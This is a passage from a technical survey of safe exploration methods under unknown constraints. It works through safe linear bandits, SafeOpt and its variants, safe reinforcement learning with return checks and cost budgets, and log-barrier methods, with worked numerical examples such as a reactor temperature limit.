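Bandit research developed similarly. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a problem in which one unknown vector determines both the loss and the limit, so the learner gets no separate readings of the limit. The learner first explores at random in a small region known to be safe. Then, among the choices certified as safe, it picks the one with the lowest plausible loss. Without safety limits, this optimism ensures that the plausible loss is never higher than the true loss of the best choice. With safety limits, the best choice may not be certified yet, and the learner incurs an extra loss, which the paper calls the "regret of safety".

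This loss depends on the slack at the optimum. If the slack is positive and the learner knows it, the learner can certify the optimum after a number of exploratory rounds proportional to 1/slack², up to logarithmic factors, and the regret is of order √T. If the slack is zero or unknown, Amani and colleagues guarantee regret of order T^(2/3). The reactor has zero slack because hotter batches are faster, so the best setting is at the temperature limit. Amani and colleagues also tried estimating the slack during exploration, which reduced regret in a simulation, but they did not prove a better rate for this method.

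In 2021, Pacchiano and co-authors avoided the exploration phase with a larger bonus for uncertainty. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) describes this approach for a learner that knows a safe action and chooses at random among actions, so that the limit holds on average over this choice. When every single action has to be safe, the learner picks the certified x with the highest value of

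θ̂·x + κ·β·s(x),

where θ̂ is the estimated reward vector and κ = 1 + 2S_θ/b. S_θ is an upper limit on the length of the true reward vector, and b is the threshold. The larger bonus makes up for the reward that the best choice loses when the learner scales it back into the certified set. The scaled-back point then looks at least as good as the true optimum, so the learner has a reason to try that direction. With S_θ = 1 and b = 0.25, κ is 9.

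*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) replaced the fixed bonus with the method that OSOCO later adopted, which chooses an action from the optimistic set and then scales it back. Both approaches have regret of order d√T. In 30 simulated problems with thresholds between 0.25 and 1, the new method did better on average. With thresholds between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar, and the fixed bonus gave more consistent results.

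Hutchinson and colleagues also consider problems in which one direction is clearly better than all others. The learner then picks a wrong direction only about (ln T)² times, and the part of the regret that grows with T falls from d√T to √T. The remaining regret comes from finding out how far the learner can safely go in the right direction.

### How much of the cost is unavoidable

In online convex optimisation, even a learner that knows all the limits cannot guarantee regret below order √T. Suppose the learner picks x between −1 and 1 in each round, and then a fair coin decides whether the cost is x or −x. Every learner has an expected total cost of zero. The best fixed choice in hindsight has an expected total cost of about −0.8√T, so the expected regret over a million rounds is about 800. Amani and colleagues cite similar lower bounds for linear bandits without safety constraints.

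OSOCO therefore has the best possible dependence on T, apart from logarithms, but unknown limits can still raise the constant. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) proves a lower bound that also grows like √T for multi-armed bandits that must remain safe with high probability, even if the losses are random rather than adversarial. Neither result shows whether OSOCO's factor of d is necessary.

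### Accepting small violations

If small violations are tolerable, the learner can avoid most of this caution. For limits drawn independently in each round, *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) cites a method with √T regret and an expected total violation of order √T. This guarantee holds only on average over runs. Markov's inequality turns it into a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, but multiplies it by 1/δ, which is 100 for δ = 1%. According to the paper, reducing this factor to ln(1/δ), which would be 4.6, is an open problem.

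Adversarial limits are harder to handle. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, a 2009 result rules out keeping both regret and total violation below order T if the benchmark is the best action that satisfies the limits on average. Later work therefore often uses a weaker benchmark, the best fixed action that satisfies the limits in every round. With this benchmark, many researchers believed that √T regret in two or more dimensions required a total violation of order √T in the worst case. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, disproved this for two dimensions by achieving a total violation of order T^(1/3). Ignoring constants, that is 100 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constrained Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026) gives a lower bound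 on violation for one method, gradient descent with projection.

Even with these results, OSOCO's caution can still be necessary, because a bound on total violation permits a single large one. In the setting of Balasundaram and colleagues, the learner also sees the entire constraint function after each choice, whereas OSOCO gets one noisy reading at one point. Some methods for adversarial limits avoid all violations. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) presents one that requires the limits to change slowly.

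## Growing a safe region when the limits are curved

If the limits are linear, a learner can take all its readings near the safe seed and still certify distant settings, as Chaudhary and Kalathil's learner does after its exploration phase. This doesn't work with curved limits, because a reading gives little information about settings several length-scales away, so the learner has to move outwards in steps. It certifies a few settings near the seed, measures at some of them and uses the results to certify a few more. The standard algorithm for this is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015.

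### SafeOpt step by step

The original SafeOpt has a single limit, a minimum for the same quantity it tries to maximise. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to any number of separate limits in SafeOpt-MC. SafeOpt-MC maximises a score f over a finite list of candidate settings, usually a grid. For the reactor, f could be the negative of the batch length. The method assumes that the slack in every limit changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings.

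Each round has five steps:

1. Compute confidence bounds at every candidate for the score and for the slack in each limit, using a Gaussian process. Where an earlier round gave a tighter bound, keep the earlier one.
2. Certify new settings. A candidate x′ joins the certified safe set if, for every limit i, some certified x satisfies l_i(x) − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0, where l_i is the lower bound on the slack.
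3. Find the possible optima. These are the certified settings whose upper bound on the score is at least as high as the best lower bound in the certified safe set.
4. Find the expanders, the certified settings whose measurement could certify new ones. A setting x is an expander if u_i(x) − L·‖x − x′‖ > 0 for some limit i and some uncertified x′, where u_i is the upper bound on the slack.
5. Among the possible optima and the expanders, measure the setting with the widest confidence interval for the score or any limit.

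The learner then starts again from the first step. If it has to stop, it recommends the certified setting with the highest lower bound on the score.

With L = 2, a setting with a slack of at least 0.4 certifies every candidate within a distance of 0.4/2 = 0.2. If the upper bound on the slack is 0.7, a favourable measurement could extend this radius to 0.35. The setting is therefore an expander if an uncertified candidate is less than 0.35 away. If a measurement raises the lower bound to 0.6, the radius grows to 0.3.

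Early on, the learner mostly explores, because the most uncertain settings tend to lie at the edge of the certified safe set. Later it alternates between expanding the set and comparing possible optima. Berkenkamp and colleagues reject always measuring the most uncertain certified setting, because the learner would use trials on settings that can neither be optimal nor expand the set.

The safe region grows more slowly when the engineer assumes a larger L. In an example with one setting x, the slack is 1 − x, the seed is at 0 and measurements are accurate to ε = 0.05. The true slope is 1. If the engineer assumes L = 2, each expansion covers half of the remaining distance to x = 0.95, where the slack equals ε, and the learner passes 0.92 after five expansions. With L = 10, it needs 33 expansions to pass the same point. Each expansion can take several measurements.

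### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and after a finite number of trials the recommended setting scores within ε of the best one in the reachable safe region. This region contains every candidate that the learner could certify by repeating the second step from the seed, if it knew the slack at each certified setting to within ε. Safety follows from the confidence bounds. To prove the rest, Berkenkamp and colleagues show that a learner that keeps measuring the most uncertain useful setting must eventually either certify a new candidate or reduce all the relevant uncertainties to ε.

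The number of trials n that the theorem requires is the smallest one satisfying

n/(β²·γ) ≥ C·(N + 1)/ε², with C = 8/ln(1 + 1/σ²).

N is the number of candidates the learner could reach with perfect measurements, and γ is the maximum information gain. With N = 1,000, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, and with β as low as 3 and γ as low as 10, the theorem requires more than 15 million trials. The factor N + 1 allows for the case where the certified safe set grows by one candidate at a time and the learner takes a full set of measurements after each addition. Halving the spacing of a two-dimensional grid therefore roughly quadruples the bound, although the new candidates have almost the same slack as their neighbours. The theorem is useful as a proof of convergence, but not for planning experiments.

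The theorem also guarantees near-optimality only within the reachable region. Suppose the reactor is safe for x between 0 and 4 and between 6 and 10, but overheats between 4 and 6. The shortest safe batch takes 48 minutes in the lower range and 41 minutes in the upper one. From a seed at x = 2, SafeOpt settles near 48 minutes and never finds the upper range.

If L and the confidence bounds are correct, no Lipschitz step can cross the unsafe strip. A step certifies every candidate within some radius, so a step from the lower range to x = 6 would also certify the unsafe settings in between. A strip of safe settings also blocks the learner if its slack is smaller than the measurement error. A second seed in the upper range solves both problems.

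### A margin that narrows from the inside

The margin β·s(x) varies from point to point and narrows where the learner measures, unlike the fixed τ of geometric shrinkage. In the earlier Gaussian process example, the learner used a single reading at x = 0 to certify settings up to just under 0.6. If it now measures a slack of 1.8 at x = 0.55, the margin there falls from 1.55 to 0.29, and the certified safe set extends to about 1.12. With further measurements, the certified safe set grows towards the true one from the inside.

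The safe region does not grow to the edge of the true safe set. If step 2 certifies x′ from a setting x whose true slack is at least ε + L·‖x − x′‖, and the slack falls by at most L·‖x − x′‖ between them, then x′ has a slack of at least ε. The whole reachable region, apart from the seed, therefore lies inside the shrunk set with τ = ε.

With curved limits, this loss can be much larger than ε. If the slack is 1 − x, tightening by 0.01 moves the limit from 1 to 0.99. If the slack is (1 − x)², the same tightening moves the limit to 0.9, because the slack changes slowly near the boundary. The bound α_D·τ from geometric shrinkage does not apply here, because it assumes flat sides.

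In their experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L, which is hard to choose, and certified settings with the Gaussian process bounds alone, as in the example above. This version is still safe with high probability, but they could not prove that it explores the whole reachable region. It also needs a different test for expanders, in which the algorithm adds a hypothetical reading equal to the upper bound, recomputes the model and counts the newly certified settings. This can take a lot of computing time. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still uses this kind of test, and stops when it can find no new safe settings and no possible improvement.

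### Separating expansion from optimisation

SafeOpt-MC compares the uncertainties of the score and the limits directly, although they may have different units. If the score varies by hundreds and a pressure limit by tenths, the score will nearly always be more uncertain, and the learner will neglect the limit. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest dividing each uncertainty by how much that function is expected to vary.

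*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the comparison by splitting the run into two stages. Its algorithm, StageOpt, measures only expanders until the safe region stops growing. It then looks for the best score inside that region by picking the certified setting with the highest upper bound on the score. The split also suits medical trials, where doctors could ask patients only about comfort at first and measure the benefit of a treatment later.

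In their main simulations, Sui and colleagues drew 30 random combinations of score and safety functions on a grid of 25 × 25 settings. They ran StageOpt and SafeOpt for 100 trials from each of ten safe seeds. StageOpt expanded the safe region at least as fast and reached a good setting sooner, though the paper reports this only as curves. The design probably favoured StageOpt, because the safety functions varied only a tenth as much as the score. One of the three scenarios had three limits, each satisfied at about 31% of settings on average. If the functions were independent, only about 3% of the grid, or 18 settings, would satisfy all three, leaving the safe region little room to expand.

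StageOpt's printed definition of an expander has a flaw when there are several limits. It requires that a single setting could certify a new candidate for all the limits at once, whereas the certification rule allows different settings to cover different limits. Suppose an uncertified setting lies midway between two certified ones, one unit from each, and L = 1. The left one has a slack of 1.05 in temperature and 0.1 in pressure, and the right one has the reverse. With precise readings, the left setting would certify the middle one for temperature and the right setting would certify it for pressure. But rough readings are enough to show that neither has a slack of 1 in both limits, and StageOpt then stops measuring them. SafeOpt-MC's definition needs only one limit, so it keeps both settings, but it can waste trials on a setting whose neighbours another limit rules out.

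Sui and colleagues used a version of StageOpt to choose spinal stimulation patterns in 564 trials with one tetraplegic patient. The algorithm tried no unsafe pattern and, after about 400 trials, did better than the physicians' best choice.

### Starting from a larger seed

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* has a different aim, which is low regret over the whole run. Its algorithm, SGP-UCB, begins with T′ random trials inside the seed. It then always picks the certified setting with the highest upper bound on the score, as StageOpt does in its second stage. The regret is at most

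B·T′ + √(C·T·β²·γ),

where B is a bound on the loss per exploratory trial and C is the same constant as before. The benchmark is the best setting in the shrunk set with τ = ε, wherever it lies, so the algorithm has to be able to certify a second safe island as well.

The algorithm explores only within the seed, so it can do so only if the seed is rich enough. For a squared exponential kernel, the analysis requires a number of seed points of order (d + ln(T/ε))^d. With 500 rounds and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 160 points for two settings and about a million for five, and an engineer who already knew a million safe points would have little need for the algorithm.

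The paper compared the average regret of SGP-UCB, StageOpt and SafeOpt-MC on 30 random problems of 500 rounds, each with 100 candidates in a disc. SGP-UCB did best with a large seed, StageOpt did relatively well with a medium-sized one, and SGP-UCB did poorly with a small one. A version of SGP-UCB without exploration did badly in every case because it never expanded the certified safe set properly.

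The ranking is weak evidence of how the methods perform in practice. The paper ran StageOpt and SafeOpt-MC with a certification rule based on L, which is more restrictive than the rule their developers use in experiments. The paper also stopped exploration when the safe region had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at most, whereas the theorem would require more than 70,000 exploratory rounds with the experiment's parameters.

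### Information instead of expanders

An expander needs only the possibility of certifying something new, however unlikely. Bottero and colleagues instead choose the measurement that is expected to reveal most about whether some other setting is safe. Their measure is entropy, which is highest when a setting is as likely to be safe as unsafe. They approximate the entropy at a setting z by

H(z) ≈ ln 2·exp( −(μ(z)/s(z))²/(π·ln 2) ).

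The entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, when the predicted slack is zero, and only 0.01 when the predicted slack is three standard deviations above zero. For each pair of a certified setting x and any other setting z, the algorithm calculates how much a reading at x would reduce the entropy at z on average. It then measures at the x from the pair with the largest reduction. This method requires neither L nor a grid.

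Bottero and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee than SafeOpt's. If the certified safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually falls to zero, but they do not prove that the learner finds the whole reachable region.

The experiments compared the new algorithm with StageOpt's expansion stage on 100 random functions of two settings, with 100 trials on each. Both methods certified settings with the Gaussian process, so L affected only StageOpt's choice of expanders. The new algorithm expanded the certified safe set at least as fast as the best version of StageOpt, and about as fast as the test based on an imagined favourable reading. With a longer length-scale, the new algorithm and StageOpt-like exploration eventually found the same region, so the advantage there was speed. All methods used β = 2, which does not guarantee safety over a whole run, and on average at most 0.05% of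 trials were unsafe.

In another test, the slack was e^(−x) + 0.05, which approaches 0.05 for large x and grows quickly as x becomes more negative. When L was too low, StageOpt treated nearly every setting as an expander and wasted trials where the slack was already large. When L was too high, it ran out of expanders as soon as the slack became small.

### The cost of a grid

The number of candidates on a grid multiplies with each new setting. With 25 values per setting, as in the StageOpt simulations, it grows as follows:

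| Settings | Candidates | Pairs of certified and uncertified candidates, if half are certified |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 625 | 98,000 |
| 3 | 15,625 | 61 million |
| 4 | 390,625 | 38 billion |
| 6 | 244 million | 15 quadrillion |

A simple search for expanders checks each of these pairs in every round. The grid spacing also has to be small compared with the length-scale. Bottero and colleagues used 700 values per setting in their comparison, which gives 490,000 candidates for two settings and would give 343 million for three.

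A coarse grid saves computing time but can stop the expansion early. With a spacing of h, the learner can move to the next candidate only if its current slack is at least ε + L·h. In the example with slack 1 − x and ε = 0.05, a spacing of 0.01 ends the reachable region at 0.94 if L = 2 and at 0.86 if L = 10. Without a grid, the learner could get arbitrarily close to 0.95 in both cases.

Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, avoid the large grid by searching along one line at a time. Their algorithm draws a line through the best setting so far, often in a random direction, runs SafeOpt on that line alone, then repeats from the best setting found. Each line needs perhaps a hundred candidates, however many parameters are being tuned, and all lines share one Gaussian process, so earlier readings remain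 useful. Kirschner and colleagues used the method to tune as many as 40 parameters of a particle accelerator.

They tested safe versions on standard functions with two to ten settings, repeating each experiment 100 times. On the two-dimensional problem, their methods ended clearly closer to the optimum than SafeOpt did. On the larger problems, they beat a variant of SafeOpt that replaces the grid with a moving swarm of candidates.

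Line searches can fail where SafeOpt succeeds. Kirschner and colleagues give the example of a U-shaped safe set. Suppose the seed is at the top of the left arm and the optimum is at the top of the right arm. The straight line between them crosses the unsafe gap. If the score falls down the left arm, the seed remains the best setting found, so every new line starts there. SafeOpt would get round the bend because it measures expanders even when their score is poor. The problem cannot arise if the safe set is convex, because the straight line from any safe setting to the optimum is then safe.

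Finding a global optimum in many dimensions is still difficult with random lines. For the version without safety limits, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to K^(−2/(d−1)), where K is the number of lines and d is the number of directions in which the score changes. With d = 10, reducing this bound by a factor of ten takes about 30,000 times as many lines. Progress is much faster near a local optimum with a bowl-like shape.

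### Recent work on many settings

Line searches may need hundreds or thousands of trials. An accelerator can run that many within minutes, but many machines cannot. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) addresses problems with about 6 to 20 settings where only a few trials are practical. It models each function as a sum of terms that each depend on one setting or a small group of settings. With six settings, there are 6 single-setting terms and 15 pairwise terms. If the true functions have this structure, a reading at one combination of settings improves predictions for many others.

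To expand faster, Wang and colleagues replace the search for expanders with a simpler rule. Among the certified settings whose lower bound on the slack is close to zero, the learner measures the one whose slack is most uncertain. This takes one pass through the candidates instead of checking every pair. They acknowledge that the rule is equivalent to searching the outer safe region only if uncertainty rises towards the boundary, which isn't always true. In their tests, the method found good settings in fewer trials than other safe methods did.

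Their theory does not yet reflect this gain. The number of trials their theorem gives as sufficient is still a product over all settings, even if the model contains only single terms. For six settings in a region one length-scale wide, with a standard deviation of 1 before any data and a target of 0.1, this number is 25⁶, or about 244 million.

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, without safety limits, has advanced much further. According to *BO-Arena* (2026), it has progressed from problems with fewer than 20 settings to some with more than 1,000. Arguably the simplest technique is to expect the length-scale to grow with the square root of the number of settings, as distances between points do. Two random points in a unit cube are typically about 1 apart with 6 settings and about 10 apart with 600. With a length-scale of 1, their values would have a correlation of 0.6 in the first case and almost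 none in the second. A length-scale of 10 restores the correlation in the second case to 0.6.

In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that even linear models can match the best methods on problems with 60 to 6,000 settings, after a transformation that keeps the search from running to the edges of the domain.

Using these techniques to model the limits is risky. In ordinary optimisation, a model that is too simple wastes some trials, but a safe learner uses the model to decide which settings are safe. In the example with a single reading, the certified safe set extended almost 0.6 length-scales from the seed. Raising the length-scale from 1 to 10 extends it to almost 6 units without any new evidence about the limit. A safe learner could still use such a model for the score, where a mistake only lowers performance, and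 use a more cautious one for the limits.

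## Safety margins in reinforcement learning

In the methods described so far, every trial starts afresh, so a poor choice in one trial does not restrict the next. In a system that moves through states, an action can be safe in itself and still lead to a state from which every further sequence of actions is unsafe. Suppose a reactor with a limit of 90 °C is at 85 °C and warming by 3 °C a minute, and its cooling valve takes two minutes to have any effect. The reactor will reach 91 °C whatever the operator does now. To stay within the limit, the operator had to open the valve by the time the reactor reached 84 °C.

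### Certifying a way back

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) solves this problem for a simple case. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, works in a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state and a rule that determines the next state. SafeMDP assumes that this rule is deterministic and that the learner knows it. The learner doesn't know how safe each state is, so it models safety with a Gaussian process, as SafeOpt does for settings. SafeOpt can jump to any certified setting, but a robot has to travel to a state and may have to get out again.

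A new state joins the set that the robot may visit only if it passes three tests:

1. The state is safe. Some state already in the set has enough certain slack to cover the largest possible change in slack between the two.
2. The robot can get there from the set with one action.
3. The robot can get back to the set, in any number of steps, through states that pass the first test.

The route back may include states the robot has never visited, as long as the algorithm can certify from the data that they are safe. Like SafeOpt, the algorithm looks for expanders within the permitted set. It picks the most uncertain one and sends the robot there by the shortest safe path. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores every state it could safely reach with measurements of a given accuracy.

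Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. A simulated rover can climb slopes of up to 30°. The map includes a crater that the rover can enter but not leave, because it can drive down slopes that it cannot climb. A test that covered only the next move would allow every step into the crater.

SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and stayed out of the crater. A version that measured the most uncertain safe transition instead of looking for expanders was also safe but covered only a small part of the area. A version without the return test soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Another version checked for a way back but ignored safety, so it treated the whole map as passable, crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action.

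The rover had two safety margins. The first was a fixed slope limit of 25°, which lowered the permitted height gain per metre by 11 centimetres. The second came from the Gaussian process and was narrower than the theorem requires. In the formula as printed, it is 1.4 standard deviations, so under the model, a transition that only just passes has about an 8% chance of breaking the 25° threshold. Turchetta and colleagues chose this value to aim for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. They also had to tune the model to make exploration both safe and worthwhile at this map resolution. The test is good evidence that the return check matters, but weaker evidence that the rover would be safe on terrain the model wasn't tuned for.

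The return test also depends on knowing where each action leads. If the wheels can slip, a planned route back works only with some probability, and the learner has to estimate that probability too.

### Tightening a cost budget

When transitions are random and unknown, researchers often express safety as a budget. In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode is at most the budget C̄.

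*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* presents an algorithm called OptPess-LP, which keeps every policy within the budget during learning, with high probability. Let H be the number of steps in an episode and S the number of states. For each action in each state, the algorithm adds a penalty to the estimated cost:

penalised cost = estimated cost + (1 + H·S)·√(Z/n).

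Here n is the number of times the learner has taken that action in that state at that step of an episode, and Z is a logarithmic term that grows slowly with the planned number of episodes. The 1 accounts for error in the cost. H·S accounts for errors in the transitions, because each of the S transition probabilities may be off by √(Z/n), and arriving in the wrong state can change the remaining cost by up to H.

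The learner considers only policies whose total penalised cost is within the budget, and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward. This amounts to subtracting a confidence term from the budget. The term is larger for policies that rely on rarely tried actions, just as the margin β·s(x) grows away from the data.

At first the penalties are so large that even a safe policy fails the test. The learner must therefore start with a policy known to be safe, whose cost C_b is known and below C̄. It runs only this policy until the policy's penalised cost falls below the midpoint of C_b and C̄, and then starts to try others.

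The gap C̄ − C_b is the slack of the safe policy, and it determines how much performance the learner loses when the budget is tightened. Suppose the optimal policy uses the whole budget and the confidence term tightens it by 0.4. The learner could satisfy the tightened budget by choosing at random between the optimal policy and the safe one before each episode. The safe policy uses C̄ − C_b less of the budget per episode on average, so it must run in a fraction 0.4/(C̄ − C_b) of episodes. That is 10% of episodes for a gap of 4 and 50% for a gap of 0.8. The same reasoning applied when OSOCO scaled a choice back towards its seed.

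### How long the learner stays with the safe policy

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, ran OptPess-LP and found that it kept to its safe policy for long periods. Like OptPess-LP, their own algorithm, DOPE, penalises uncertain costs and rewards exploration. It adds optimism about the transitions by choosing, from all the transition models that fit the data, the one that makes its policy look best. The penalty on the costs is large enough to cover the difference between the chosen model and the true one, so the policy stays within the real budget.

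With A actions and K episodes, the regret bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, are:

OptPess-LP: H³·√(S³·A·K) / (C̄ − C_b)

DOPE: H³·S·√(A·K) / (C̄ − C_b)

DOPE's regret bound is lower by a factor of √S. Halving the gap, C̄ − C_b, doubles both bounds. The gap matters even more in the initial phase, because the number of episodes in which DOPE runs the safe policy is of order S²·A·H⁴/(C̄ − C_b)², so halving the gap quadruples that number.

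In one simulation by Bura and colleagues, a wireless base station streams media to a device. The device's buffer holds up to 20 packets, which gives 21 states. In each of ten steps, the station chooses between a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, and a slow one, which delivers a packet with probability 0.1. The objective is to keep the buffer from running empty. Each use of the fast service costs 1. The budget is 5 and the safe policy costs 1, so the gap between the budget and that cost is 4.

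OptPess-LP takes so long here because it leaves the safe policy only when the total penalty over ten steps is below 2. With a billion planned episodes, δ = 5% and correct estimates, the formulas require about 40 million visits to each state and action that the safe policy uses, at each step of the episode. By the same calculation, DOPE needs about 300,000. Most of the difference comes from next states that never occur. The buffer can change by only one packet per step, yet OptPess-LP allows for errors in the probabilities of all 21 next states. DOPE's margin depends on the estimated variance of each transition, so it shrinks much faster for transitions that never happen.

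In the simulations, averaged over 20 runs, both algorithms stayed within the budget. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first, then at a square-root rate, while OptPess-LP had not yet explored enough to make this change. An algorithm without the safety requirement learned fastest but exceeded the budget considerably. Bura and colleagues also found that less cautious safe policies reduced regret, though not dramatically.

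The theory is still loose even for these tiny problems. If we ignore constants and logarithms, DOPE's regret bound for the streaming problem falls below the worst possible regret, 10 per episode, only after about 550,000 episodes. Both algorithms also keep a separate count for every state-action pair, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* offers a second algorithm for a learner that knows how much slack some policy has but does not know the policy itself. The algorithm subtracts from the budget an explicit margin that shrinks roughly like 1/√k, where k is the episode number. This keeps the total violation bounded, but later cautious episodes can cancel earlier violations in that total. The bound is also huge, of order 100 million for the streaming problem, ignoring constants and logarithms.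 A policy that overspent by the maximum of 5 in every episode would take more than 20 million episodes to reach it.

### When only the final policy has to be safe

If the learner has a simulator, violations during learning do no harm, and only the final policy has to meet the limit. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many simulated transitions are needed to find such a policy. Their limit requires a second reward, such as battery charge, to total at least b. Rewards further in the future count for less, and H now stands for the effective horizon, 1/(1 − discount factor). With a discount factor of 0.99, H is 100.

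They distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may miss the limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not miss it at all. In both cases its reward must be within ε of the best. The numbers of samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, are:

relaxed: S·A·H³/ε²

strict: S·A·H⁵/(ε²·ζ²)

The Slater constant ζ is the largest amount by which any policy's constraint value exceeds the required minimum b. If small violations are acceptable, the sample complexity bound is the same as for an MDP without constraints, so adding a constraint requires almost no extra samples.

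For strict feasibility, the learner solves the estimated problem with the limit raised from b to b′ = b + Δ. Mixing the best policy with the safest one, with weight Δ/ζ on the safest, meets the raised limit and loses at most H·Δ/ζ in reward. To keep this loss within ε, Δ can be at most ε·ζ/H. The learner must then estimate the constraint to within about Δ, and replacing ε with ε·ζ/H in the relaxed bound gives the strict bound, including its extra factor.

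Strict feasibility therefore takes H²/ζ² times as many samples. With H = 100, values go up to 100, and the factor is 100 if the safest policy has a slack of 10, or 10,000 if it has a slack of 1. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case. The learner doesn't need to know ζ in advance, because it can use additional samples to estimate ζ to within a factor of two.

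The same pattern appears in later papers on related problems. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) raises every limit in the same way. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) treats long-run averages instead of discounted totals. It tightens the limit by ε·ζ/32, and its sample size again grows like 1/(ε²·ζ²).

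Even the strict guarantee applies to an average over policies. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues produces a sequence of policies and returns a mixture that picks one at random. The mixture meets the limit, but some of its policies may not, so an engineer who deploys a single policy from the sequence has no guarantee that it meets the limit.

### Log barriers

The budget methods work with a finite list of states. Log-barrier methods instead adjust a policy's parameters directly, so they can handle continuous states and curved limits. Let f(x) be the objective to minimise and let slack_i(x) be the slack in limit i. The learner minimises

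B(x) = f(x) − η·Σ log(slack_i(x)).

Here η is a small weight, no longer a step size. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the slack approaches zero, so B(x) grows to infinity at the edge of the true safe set. When the learner is close to a limit, following the slope of B downhill moves it away.

If the learner minimises −x over one setting x, subject to the limit x ≤ 1, the slope of B is −1 + η/(1 − x). The slope is zero where the slack 1 − x equals η. With η = 0.1, the learner settles at x = 0.9, where the objective is 0.1 worse than at the best safe setting, x = 1. More generally, the slack where the learner settles is η divided by the limit's multiplier, which is the rate at which the objective would improve if the limit were loosened. The method therefore leaves a smaller margin at limits that affect the objective more, whereas geometric shrinkage tightens every limit by the same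 τ.

The barrier alone does not make the learner safe, because a long step could jump over it. LB-SGD, the algorithm in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022), therefore limits each step so that no slack can fall by more than half. In the example, a learner with a slack above η = 0.1 may move towards the limit but keeps at least half its slack. If its slack is below 0.1, the barrier's slope moves it away from the limit. With exact readings and a suitable start, its slack can never fall below η/2 = 0.05. A second cap on the step, based on the barrier's curvature, keeps the slack above 0.1 in this example.

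To halve the slack at most, the simplest rule is to divide the current slack by twice the steepest slope that the constraint can have anywhere. LB-SGD uses a less cautious rule, which allows a distance of

slack / (2·|slope| + √(slack·M)),

where the slope is the one in the direction of the step and M limits how fast slopes can change. Take the limit x² ≤ 1, for which M = 2 and the steepest slope is 2. At x = 0, the simple rule allows a step of 0.25. The constraint is flat there, so the new rule allows 0.71, which leaves exactly half the slack. At x = 0.9, both rules allow just under 0.05. The gain is therefore largest in the interior of the safe set, where the learner has little reason to move slowly.

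The learner has only estimates of the slack and slope, so it uses a lower confidence bound on the slack and an upper confidence bound on the slope. It also needs a starting point with positive slack in every limit, an upper bound on M, and a direction near the boundary that leads away from all the nearby limits at once. A narrow corridor violates the last condition, because moving away from one wall brings the learner closer to the other.

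### Why barriers need so many readings

Near a limit, a small error in the slack changes the barrier's slope a lot. When the slack is about η, an error of σ in it changes the slope by roughly σ/η. To reach an accuracy of ε, the learner sets η to about ε and must also keep the error in the slope below ε, so σ must be about ε². This requires averaging about 1/ε⁴ readings per round. LB-SGD needs about 1/ε³ rounds for non-convex problems, for a total of about 1/ε⁷ readings. If the learner can measure only values and has to estimate slopes from differences between nearby points, the total rises to d²/ε⁷ for d settings.

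According to Fereydounian and colleagues, an earlier method from *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization* (2019) needs on the order of d³/ε⁷ readings. Usmanova and colleagues give d³/ε⁹ for a 2020 version that also covers functions with kinks. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the 2019 method needs ten billion readings and the 2020 version a trillion, compared with a billion for LB-SGD.

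A billion trials are too many to run on a real machine, and the safety requirement accounts for some of them. For convex problems with unknown limits, LB-SGD needs d²/ε⁶ readings, while the best practical method that Usmanova and colleagues cite for known limits needs d²/ε³. At ε = 0.1, LB-SGD needs a thousand times as many readings. These are upper bounds, so a better method might narrow the gap, and Usmanova and colleagues know of no lower bound for convex problems with unknown limits.

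LB-SGD guarantees with high probability that all its measurements are safe, including those at the nearby points it uses to estimate slopes. The guarantee for Reliable Frank-Wolfe does not cover those nearby points. Each round of LB-SGD needs little computation, whereas safe Bayesian optimisation slows down as measurements accumulate. However, LB-SGD may stop at a poor local optimum if the problem is not convex.

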